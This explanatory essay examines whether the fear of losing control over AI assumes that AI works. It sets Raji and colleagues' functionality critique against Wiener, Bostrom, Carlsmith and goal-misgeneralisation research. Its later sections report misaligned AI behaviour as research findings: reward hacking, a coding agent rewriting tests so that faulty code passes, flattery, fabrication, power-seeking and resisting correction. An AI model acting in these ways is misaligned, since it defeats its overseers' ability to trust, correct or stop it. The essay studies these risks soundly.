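# Does the Fear of Losing Control over AI Assume That AI Works?

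## Objectives, training and what losing control means

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop an AI system, or the processes they have handed over to AI. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks with over 100 expert contributors, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Its best-known form concerns a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors objected in 2022 that such fears assume that the AI industry can make its systems carry out the objectives it declares, while many of the systems in use do not work. Judging this objection, the functionality critique, requires knowing how AI systems come to behave as they do and what the people who first stated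 the worry wrote.

### How training produces behaviour

Most current AI systems learn from data, whereas a conventional computer program follows rules that somebody wrote. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies learning from data, more than any one design, as what these systems have in common.

The usual design is a neural network, which passes information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set by training. The network produces an output, and an algorithm scores it and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The largest models train on billions or trillions of examples. If θ is the set of all the weights and L is the loss, a number that rises as outputs get worse, training looks for the θ that minimizes the average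 of L over the examples. Developers choose L and the examples, but they do not choose θ, and nobody writes a goal into it.

Developers can declare an objective for a language model through data, rewards and instructions. They begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from across the internet. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score may come from people who rate the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Once the system is in use, a developer or user tells it in ordinary language what to do. These instructions don't change the model's weights, but they work because earlier training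 has shaped how the model responds to them.

The declared objective is what developers or users tell a system to achieve, through instructions, metrics or rewards. The learned objective is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour tends towards, whether or not anyone declared it. Training brings the two together only to the extent that good behaviour scores higher than bad behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour training will produce, and that it can go wrong through misspecification or goal misgeneralisation. Misspecification is a gap between what people want and the objective they specify. In an experiment they cite, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In a more familiar case, described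 by the United Nations panel, language models can present fabrications as facts because training them to predict the next token rewards fluent, plausible text, which is easier to produce than true text. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an objective that matches the specified one in training but departs from it in new conditions.

### Agents

The United Nations panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act by itself towards goals with the tools it has. The model inside may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. Developers add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or the use of a whole computer. The model then works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and planning again. Users usually state the goal in a sentence or two.

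Agents matter for control because they turn outputs into actions. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have acted on a bad plan before anyone reads it. Agents also work alone for increasingly long periods. The panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

In an older, more philosophical sense, an agent is anything that uses a model of the world to pursue objectives. A product can be an agent in the engineers' sense even if we don't know what its learned objective is, or whether it has a stable one.

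### The wrong purpose, pursued well

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the worry its classic statement. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) drew on programs that learned to play checkers by reviewing past games and adjusting how much weight they gave to features of a position, such as the value or mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that programmers of learning machines lose an effective understanding of how the machines reach their moves.

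Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine that was faster than them, even if it was no cleverer. If it acts on incoming data at a pace nobody can match, its operators may not know until too late that they should turn it off. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

Most of Wiener's examples involve literal-minded obedience. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell. A military machine that has learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener therefore warns that people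 who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". The danger he describes combines a wrong purpose with an inability to intervene in time.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example of a machine with the wrong purpose. In it, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, a machine whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of people, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. The machine converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

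Two later theses explain why Bostrom took the example seriously. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have sensible goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, staying in operation and improving one's own abilities, are useful for almost any final goal. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have reason to do harmful things to achieve it. In one version of the story, the machine only has to make exactly one million paperclips, but because it can never be wholly certain that it has counted them correctly, it turns the solar system into equipment for counting.

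AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by Peter Salib, retells that version and stresses that nothing in it malfunctions. It also describes how today's models differ from that picture. Language models get much of their behaviour by imitating human text, their aims in conversation look vaguely human, and they do not seem to maximise anything. The essay cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it vastly overstated to call catastrophe the default outcome. However, reasoning models are trained further to give correct answers in subjects where a computer can check them. This resembles how game-playing programs learn, and the essay warns that it could pull models back towards stranger behaviour.

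In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, restated the problem without superintelligence. He describes a system that optimises a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n. The system will often set the other variables to extreme values, because the objective ignores them and even a tiny gain in what it measures can justify any change in what it leaves out. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the solution may be very bad for them. In Wiener's factory, the objective includes the number of bottles made but not the number people will buy.

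Russell himself uses the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Writing for OpenMind, he complained that AI research, like economics and statistics, studies how to achieve objectives but assumes that someone has implanted them in the machine. In the essay *If We Succeed*, he proposes dropping that assumption and building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer more to people.

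All three writers see the problem as a gap between what people want and what they ask for. Machine learning may add a second gap, between what they ask for and what training produces.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Wiener's fables and Bostrom's paperclips are illustrations. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), set the worry out as an argument with numbered premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it hold. By 2070, in paraphrase:

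1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
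5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith defines the three properties in the first premise. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of how the world works. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

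Carlsmith states these demanding requirements as conditions, not as a description of the systems of 2021. He gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. Doubt about any premise lowers the product. For example, six premises at 60 per cent each would give a little under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's own total was about 5 per cent in April 2021, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, and he called the numbers subjective and unstable. Someone who doubts that AI will ever work well enough can give the first premise a low probability.

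Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a capable agent with the wrong objective might resist correction that would interfere with that objective. Ordinary accidents are different. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the cleanup. He grants that AI systems that do not seek power may also do a lot of harm. But the power they already have limits that harm, and they will not fight to keep it, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

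### What counts as losing control

Official definitions are less specific than Carlsmith's premises about how control is lost. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens its user, as an early version of one leading product did, has behaved in a way nobody intended, but it doesn't meet this definition because its developer can still change it or switch it off.

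They name three conditions that would all have to be met. The AI systems would have to be capable of undermining control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also have to be inclined to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone directs them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that they tend to act in ways that conflict with people's intentions. And people would have to deploy them where they have the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, say), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

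Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities and reported that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would acquire them. The United Nations panel, writing in July 2026, gave more weight to problems that were already visible. It found that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that cases of AI agents violating their instructions are accumulating, and that the risk grows significantly as people give systems more agency.

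People could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In the sudden form, familiar from fiction, a capable system escapes its constraints and nobody can stop it. *Q&A* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as models diverging from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired outcomes. It borrows Hemingway's line about how people go bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss as most likely, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

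Bengio and colleagues call loss of control active when AI systems themselves undermine control, and passive when broad adoption undermines it because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. The distinction does not depend on speed, so an active loss could still take years.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed existing definitions and found that most concern control over the AI itself, which people lose when they fail to constrain a system or it escapes their oversight. A smaller body of work is about whether people keep control over the things they care about. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, whom the review discusses, describe the economy, culture and states gradually drifting away from human preferences as AI spreads through them, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Chin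 and colleagues also take this broader view, defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

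## The argument that AI must work before it can be dangerous

In Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's paperclip story, the machine does its job. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that many of the AI products then in use did not work. They argue that scholars and policymakers who discuss the dangers of AI often take for granted that it works, which they call the functionality assumption. They find this assumption in several places, including the fear of losing control over AI.

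### Products that did not work

Functionality means that a deployed system does the job it is sold or used for. Raji and colleagues found it hard to define more exactly, so they collected examples of failures instead. One difficulty is that no product can be fit for its intended use if that use is impossible. Another is that a product that meets its vendor's specification may still not solve the problem, because the specification was inadequate.

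"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, selected from a repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalists. In each case, someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and its failure caused the reported harm. The paper tags the cases by what went wrong and merges the tags into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
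|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the task, either in principle or with the data that exist | Inferring "criminality" from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation or missing safety features | A carbon monoxide detector that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | New conditions, deliberate attacks or uses that nobody planned for | A search engine that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of what not to do |
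| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about what the product can do | "AI" bookkeeping that dozens of human accountants mostly did by hand |

Some of these failures did great damage. Michigan's MiDAS algorithm, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy because he was wrongly flagged, and the state took two years to clear him.

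In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure, because far more effort went into catching cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated.

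Idaho built a formula in 2011 to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and used the rest. When people asked why their allowances had suddenly fallen, the state told them the formula was a trade secret. It took a class action to get the formula disclosed. Even the officials who reviewed appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

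The 283 cases show many ways AI can fail, but not how often it does. Raji and colleagues chose cases in which something had failed and did not count the products that worked. Many of the cases involve narrow tools for scoring or classifying people, and some involve no machine learning, so they are weak evidence about what later, more general systems could do.

But the critique also applies to general-purpose models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim forerunner of the 2026 safety report, describes how GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10 per cent. Some lawyers then began to use the model professionally. It did substantially worse when researchers changed the test conditions or compared it only with people who had passed at their first attempt. Lawyers who had relied on it faced severe professional consequences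 for errors such as inaccurate citations.

Some of these failures disappear as models improve. The search engine got the seizure question wrong because its language model could not handle negation, and Bengio's interim report cites research suggesting that general gains in capability fix this kind of mistake. But even a more capable system could not tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, because faces do not contain that information.

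### From faulty products to a premature fear

Raji and colleagues discuss loss of control in a single paragraph, where they call the worry about an agent too intelligent for people to control "extremely premature". They write that fears of misspecified objectives, runaway feedback loops and misalignment presume "an industry that can get AI systems to execute on any clearly declared objectives", so that the main challenge left is to choose a suitable goal. They argue that if the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

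With the rest of their paper behind it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To fear losing control of AI is to fear that it will work too well, pursuing a badly chosen objective so effectively that people cannot stop it.
2. AI cannot work too well unless it works.
3. So the fear presupposes an industry that can make its systems carry out the objectives it declares.
4. Many deployed systems do not do what their makers declare.
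5. So the fear is premature.
6. Assuming that AI works draws attention away from the people whom faulty products harm today, and from legal remedies that already exist.
7. So functionality should come first.

The argument contains two claims, and people can accept one without the other. Steps 1 to 3 are a logical claim about what the fear assumes, and its truth doesn't depend on how well AI works. The later steps are a claim about priorities, which depends on the state of the technology and on where attention goes. An engineer might agree that only working AI is dangerous, but expect AI to work soon and start preparing. A campaigner might think that broken AI could also get out of control, but still want to help the victims of MiDAS first.

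### Criti-hype

The priority claim draws on Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype. The critic accepts a company's claims about how powerful its product is, then treats that power as a danger. Raji and colleagues repeat Vinsel's example of disinformation researchers who accept companies' claims that recommendation algorithms can control what people buy or how they vote, although the algorithms have little ability to do either. Cambridge Analytica became notorious for supposedly targeting voters psychologically, but its product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. Raji and colleagues also borrow Vinsel's phrase "wishful worries" for fears that can come true only once the technology works.

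Others have since used the idea against fears of human extinction. A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel as a guest, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, introduces such fears as the sort of thing people say when they are selling something. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions that AI will save the world and predictions that it will destroy it as two forms of the same hype.

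Criti-hype is a good reason to check a company's claims before repeating them, as the Cambridge Analytica case shows, but it is weak evidence that the claims are false and weaker evidence that they will stay false. Companies can profit from a justified fear. The diagnosis also doesn't fit everyone who has had the fear, since Wiener was worrying about checkers-playing programs long before there was an AI industry to promote.

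Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, points out that calling a tool hype makes a technical claim that it cannot do what its promoters promise. This claim can be tested, and a better tool can make it out of date. Blix also objects that AI has always been a series of political projects as well as a technical tool, and that a purely technical verdict leaves these projects out. For example, a government that wants to cut its welfare rolls may be content with an algorithm that wrongly denies people benefits.

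### Whether the worry comes too early

There is good evidence that functionality gets too little attention. Raji and colleagues cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and co-authors, in which only one guideline explicitly suggested ensuring that AI meets the public's expectations. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions.

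The neglect is harmful because the law already has ways to deal with products that do not work. As Raji and colleagues put it, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a consumer product without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. It can seek an injunction, and it often reaches long-term settlements that let it fine a company for later violations. Buyers have an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, although compensation is limited roughly to the value of the sale. Discrimination cases also become easier to win when a tool does not work, because the law requires a tool that disadvantages a protected group to at least predict what it is meant to predict.

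Product liability is less promising. When Raji and colleagues wrote, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, partly because courts had not settled whether software counts as a product. They think cases of basic dysfunction should be simpler than arguments about obscure bugs, since nobody should have put such products on the market. They also recommend audits before deployment, modelled on those in aerospace, and performance requirements in public procurement, but warn against leaving companies to regulate themselves.

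Most of these remedies compare a product with what its seller promised, so they are less useful against the older fear of losing control. A product can do exactly what was promised and still cause harm, as King Midas's gift did, and a warranty would not cover that harm. Rules based on the injury itself apply to more of these cases. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against practices that cause consumers substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid, if the benefits do not outweigh it.

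Legislators have taken up the functionality critique unevenly. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) covers three kinds of system that critics regard as impossible: those meant to detect emotions or personality, predict crime, or infer gender or sexuality. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion detection at work and in education, with exemptions for criminal investigations. In the United States, Sharma found no major federal policy on any of the three.

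The fear of losing control is less clearly to blame for this. Raji and colleagues also find the functionality assumption in research on fairness and explainability, and in campaigns to widen access to AI tools. Even if nobody worried about superintelligence, an auditor of hiring software could still fail to check whether the software works.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test a broader version of the complaint, which they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms by raising investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present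 harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding for organisations in the field, held steady or grew. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

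This evidence is suggestive, comes mostly from American politics, and concerns deepfakes and bias more than functionality. One of the authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort removing bias from training data. Public attention may grow to cover both subjects, but researchers' time is limited. Vinsel made this kind of complaint again in a 2024 essay. According to NEPC's summary of it, *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel laments that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which have not harmed anyone.

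In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many researchers would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, but often speak and act as if it covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. Work on bias, misinformation or privacy is then treated as marginal. They think this matters because a field's boundaries affect who works together, what gets funded and which experts politicians hear. They want the field to include every kind of harm and to judge each project on its merits. Their argument supports the critics' complaint that present harms are neglected, but not the view that it is premature to worry about losing control over AI.

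Whether a worry is premature depends on how long it takes to prepare. Learning how to keep control of AI systems will take some number of years, and it can wait only while systems that people could lose control of are comfortably further away than that. The failure of today's products is a reason, though not a very strong one, to think those systems are far away, but it isn't evidence about how long the preparation will take.

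Neither number is easy to estimate. Bengio's interim report found broad agreement in 2024 that existing general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. The report added that if the risk proved large, dealing with it might require fundamental technical progress, and that it was unclear whether this would need many years of preparatory work. Two years later, the United Nations panel still knew of no reliable methods of control, and the judgment "extremely premature" had become hard to defend.

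Testing products before release, investigating incidents and restricting where a system may be used would help against both a faulty benefits algorithm and a capable agent with the wrong objective. In an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Roel Dobbe tried to connect the two literatures by applying the vocabulary of a well-known 2016 research agenda on machine learning accidents to incidents involving deployed systems. The vocabulary covered a range of these incidents, but they argued that a full explanation also had to include the people and institutions around the machine.

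Bengio's interim report, which Raji helped write, went further in the same direction. It reprinted the 2022 taxonomy of failures, and its chapter on risks from malfunctions covers faulty products, bias and loss of control in turn.

### Working too well

Raji and colleagues cite a 2019 TED talk by the AI researcher Janelle Shane, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* (transcript hosted by Amara), for the idea that AI is dangerous because it will work too well. But the talk is about weak AI. Shane puts the computing power of the systems of the time at about that of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee, and says they are nowhere near smart enough to rebel.

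In *The Weird World of AI*, an extract from her book, Shane argues that the danger of AI is "not that it’s too smart but that it’s not ...". The danger, she says, is that it will "do exactly what we ask it to do". If you give it a pile of robot parts and ask for a robot that gets from A to B, it tends to build a tower that falls over and lands on B. Simulated robots trained to move fast may somersault, twitch along the floor or exploit errors in the simulation's mathematics. Amazon trained a résumé-sorting program on the résumés of people it had hired, and the program learned to avoid applicants who had been to women's colleges.

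So the talk does not quite support the point Raji and colleagues cite it for. They count misspecified objectives among the fears that presuppose a competent industry, but the talk describes misspecified objectives in barely competent systems. Some of their own cases also seem to combine a faulty product with a misspecified objective. For example, they say crime prediction is practically impossible because nobody has accurate data on where crimes happen, so developers fall back on a poor proxy such as police records.

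Shane's examples do support Raji and colleagues on two points. First, the tower does get to B, so the system is good enough to satisfy the measure it was given. Second, nobody lost control of the tower. A system pursuing a wrong objective needs far more ability than this, or far more power over people, to cause a catastrophe.

These examples also show why step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Step 2 is true if "works" means being effective at something, but step 3 is about an industry that can make AI do whatever it is told, which is a much stronger condition. A system could be very effective and still not do what its makers said it would.

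### Four things the fear might presuppose

The fear of losing control could rest on any of four assumptions:

- **(a)** Today's developers can make AI systems carry out any objective they declare.
- **(b)** Future developers will be able to do this.
- **(c)** Future AI systems will effectively pursue some objective, whether or not anyone declared it.
- **(d)** AI will have large effects or hold real power, whatever it pursues, and even if it pursues nothing.

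Raji and colleagues say that the fear presupposes (a), and their cases are good evidence that (a) was false in 2022. But few people who worry about superintelligence think they are describing today's products. The cases count against (b) only if the failures are likely to last. Raji and colleagues fairly warn against assuming that the industry will "inevitably" overcome such failures, but assuming that it won't would be just as unwise.

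The classic stories seem to depend on something like (b). Bostrom's machine faithfully pursues the goal that its programmers gave it by mistake. But Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive ones that seek power. If (b) were true without exception, developers could tell their systems not to seek power, and the premise would fail. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on (c) and a good deal of doubt about (b). If the industry cannot make its systems do as they are told, this version of the fear becomes more plausible, as long as the systems are effective at something.

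Raji and colleagues could reply that (c) still assumes AI that works, since a system that cannot reliably fill in a benefits form is unlikely to carry out a long plan of its own. This objection is stronger than the one about declared objectives. Its force depends on whether a system can be both highly capable and unreliable, and whether it needs consistent aims to be dangerous.

Assumption (d) is the least demanding. MiDAS and the Idaho formula had real power over people's lives even though they did not work. On a small scale, Idaho's appeals officials had already lost the ability to correct a system that was not trying to achieve anything. That is still far from a whole society losing control, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect institutions to be slow to hand critical decisions to unreliable AI. But if (d) is enough, people could lose control over AI before it works.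 The later sections test all four assumptions, starting with how far the objective a system learns can differ from the one its developers declared.

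## Declared objectives and the objectives systems learn

Raji and colleagues count misalignment among the fears that assume the industry can make its systems do as they are told. Most people who study misalignment use the word to mean that developers lack this ability. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defines the alignment problem as the challenge of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. By this definition, developers have an alignment problem when they declare one objective and get a system that pursues another, and that should not reassure someone who fears losing control of AI.

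On this reply, some of the functionality critique's own evidence counts against it, but not all of it does, because a system may also fail for lack of ability. Dung gives the example of a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre players even though its moves make sense as attempts to win, which is what its designer wanted. Nobody needs to worry about losing control of such a program. The more failures are like this one, the less of the critique's evidence supports the reply.

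### Wrong aims and missing abilities

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players usually try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting closer to the finish. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward. As Dung recounts, the agent found a spot where it could circle, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and score more than it could have by racing. It carried out the declared objective very well. This is misspecification, as in Wiener's bottle factory, and also reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the developers meant it to measure.

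In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. The training levels varied too much for the agent to memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

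The declared objective was correct, but in every training level "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Researchers measured this in *CoinRun* (2023) by training an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moving the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50 per cent. Anything that keeps moving right will often bump into the coin, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

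The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew its cause. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Developers of a more complicated system would first have to work out which two objectives their training had failed to separate.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed a wrong aim in one test and a missing ability in another. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know at the start. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could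 observe that its rewards were now negative. In another trial, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

Unlike the stuck agent, which could no longer navigate, the agent following the anti-expert navigated very well, and this made its score worse. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the competent follower kept losing points. Langosco and colleagues conclude more generally that an incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

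### The drone that shoots people wearing hats

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, on the blog Thing of Things, Ozy Brennan uses this lesson to respond to people who aren't worried about AI because it is so bad at things. Suppose a military drone shoots a child. It may be unable to aim or to make sense of its camera images. Or perhaps all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, so it learned to shoot people wearing hats, and the child was wearing one. In either case, the drone has failed at the job its makers declared. But a drone that can't aim kills people only by coincidence, while one that targets people in hats becomes more dangerous as its aim improves.

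Brennan thinks many of the stupid things AI systems do are like the hats. Language models make things up because training rewards a lucky guess and gives no credit for "I don't know". They flatter users because human raters tend to prefer flattering answers. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes is able to leave the tests alone. Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand, without implying that an AI system is conscious. Dung uses the word in a similarly undemanding sense, in which a system has a goal if saying so helps people predict, understand or control what it does.

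A reader objected in the comments that this makes every bug a case of misalignment. If any departure from what people wanted counts, so does a fault in an old-fashioned program without machine learning. The reader thought alignment had been worth studying separately because it described a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as if it were actively hostile, and that most of Brennan's examples did not show this risk.

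The objection is right about the slogan, because calling a faulty carbon monoxide detector misaligned explains nothing about it. However, the drone example depends on a narrower distinction, which Shah and colleagues offer a way to draw. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task well by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it on a little data, and can do so quickly compared with teaching it from scratch. This suggests testing whether the same system can do the task when somebody prompts, rewards or trains it a little differently. If it can, it already had the ability and was using it for something else.

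Shah and colleagues describe a mistake that looks like stupidity. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer works out a sum after asking the user for the values of two unknown letters. Then they gave it sums with no unknowns. When asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" After the user told it, it correctly answered 8. Gopher could add, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question before answering. Including an example with no unknowns might well have corrected this.

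Dung looks for similar signs. One is that the behaviour people wanted is no harder than what the system did. For example, racing a boat is easier than finding the one spot where going in circles scores points. Another is that weaker systems sometimes behave better, since a less capable agent might have missed the exploit and raced. The third is that a small change to the prompt helps, as when GPT-3 did better at mathematics when prompted to think step by step.

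The drone's makers could test it by briefly retraining it on pictures of bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats. If it soon learned to tell soldiers from civilians, it could already see well enough. Otherwise, its camera may have been too poor to show anything but hats.

Ordinary bugs do not pass this test. No prompt or reward will enable a system to detect a person's "criminality" from a photograph of their face, and the carbon monoxide detector needs a new design. Many of the 283 cases that Raji and colleagues examined are like this, and some, such as the bookkeeping that human accountants did by hand, involved hardly any AI that could be misaligned. So the direct reply answers only the cases where a system has the ability but uses it for some other end.

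"Quickly" is a matter of degree in this test, and a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Dung admits that ability and alignment sometimes can't be separated cleanly. For example, a language model that isn't good enough at generalising from its raters' feedback may fall back on plain text prediction. Passing the test is also weak evidence of danger, since Gopher's question passes and could not hurt anyone.

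### Guessing

A language model that lacks the answer to a question can output "I don't know" or a guess. Outputting "I don't know" takes almost no skill, so when a model guesses instead, the cause seems to be its training rather than a lack of ability.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should then guess only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right if the penalty is one point, or more than 75 per cent if the penalty is three. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore learn to guess at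 very different rates if they were trained with different penalties.

Rewards may not be the whole explanation. Dung recounts that human raters marked ChatGPT down for answers they judged false, but it kept making things up and once insisted that 47 is larger than 64. Dung attributes this to tendencies left over from pre-training. Raters can also mistake a false answer for a true one and reward it.

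To apply the test, somebody would have to change a single model's instructions or rewards and see whether it guessed less. It might or might not, because recognising that it doesn't know something is also an ability, which the model may lack.

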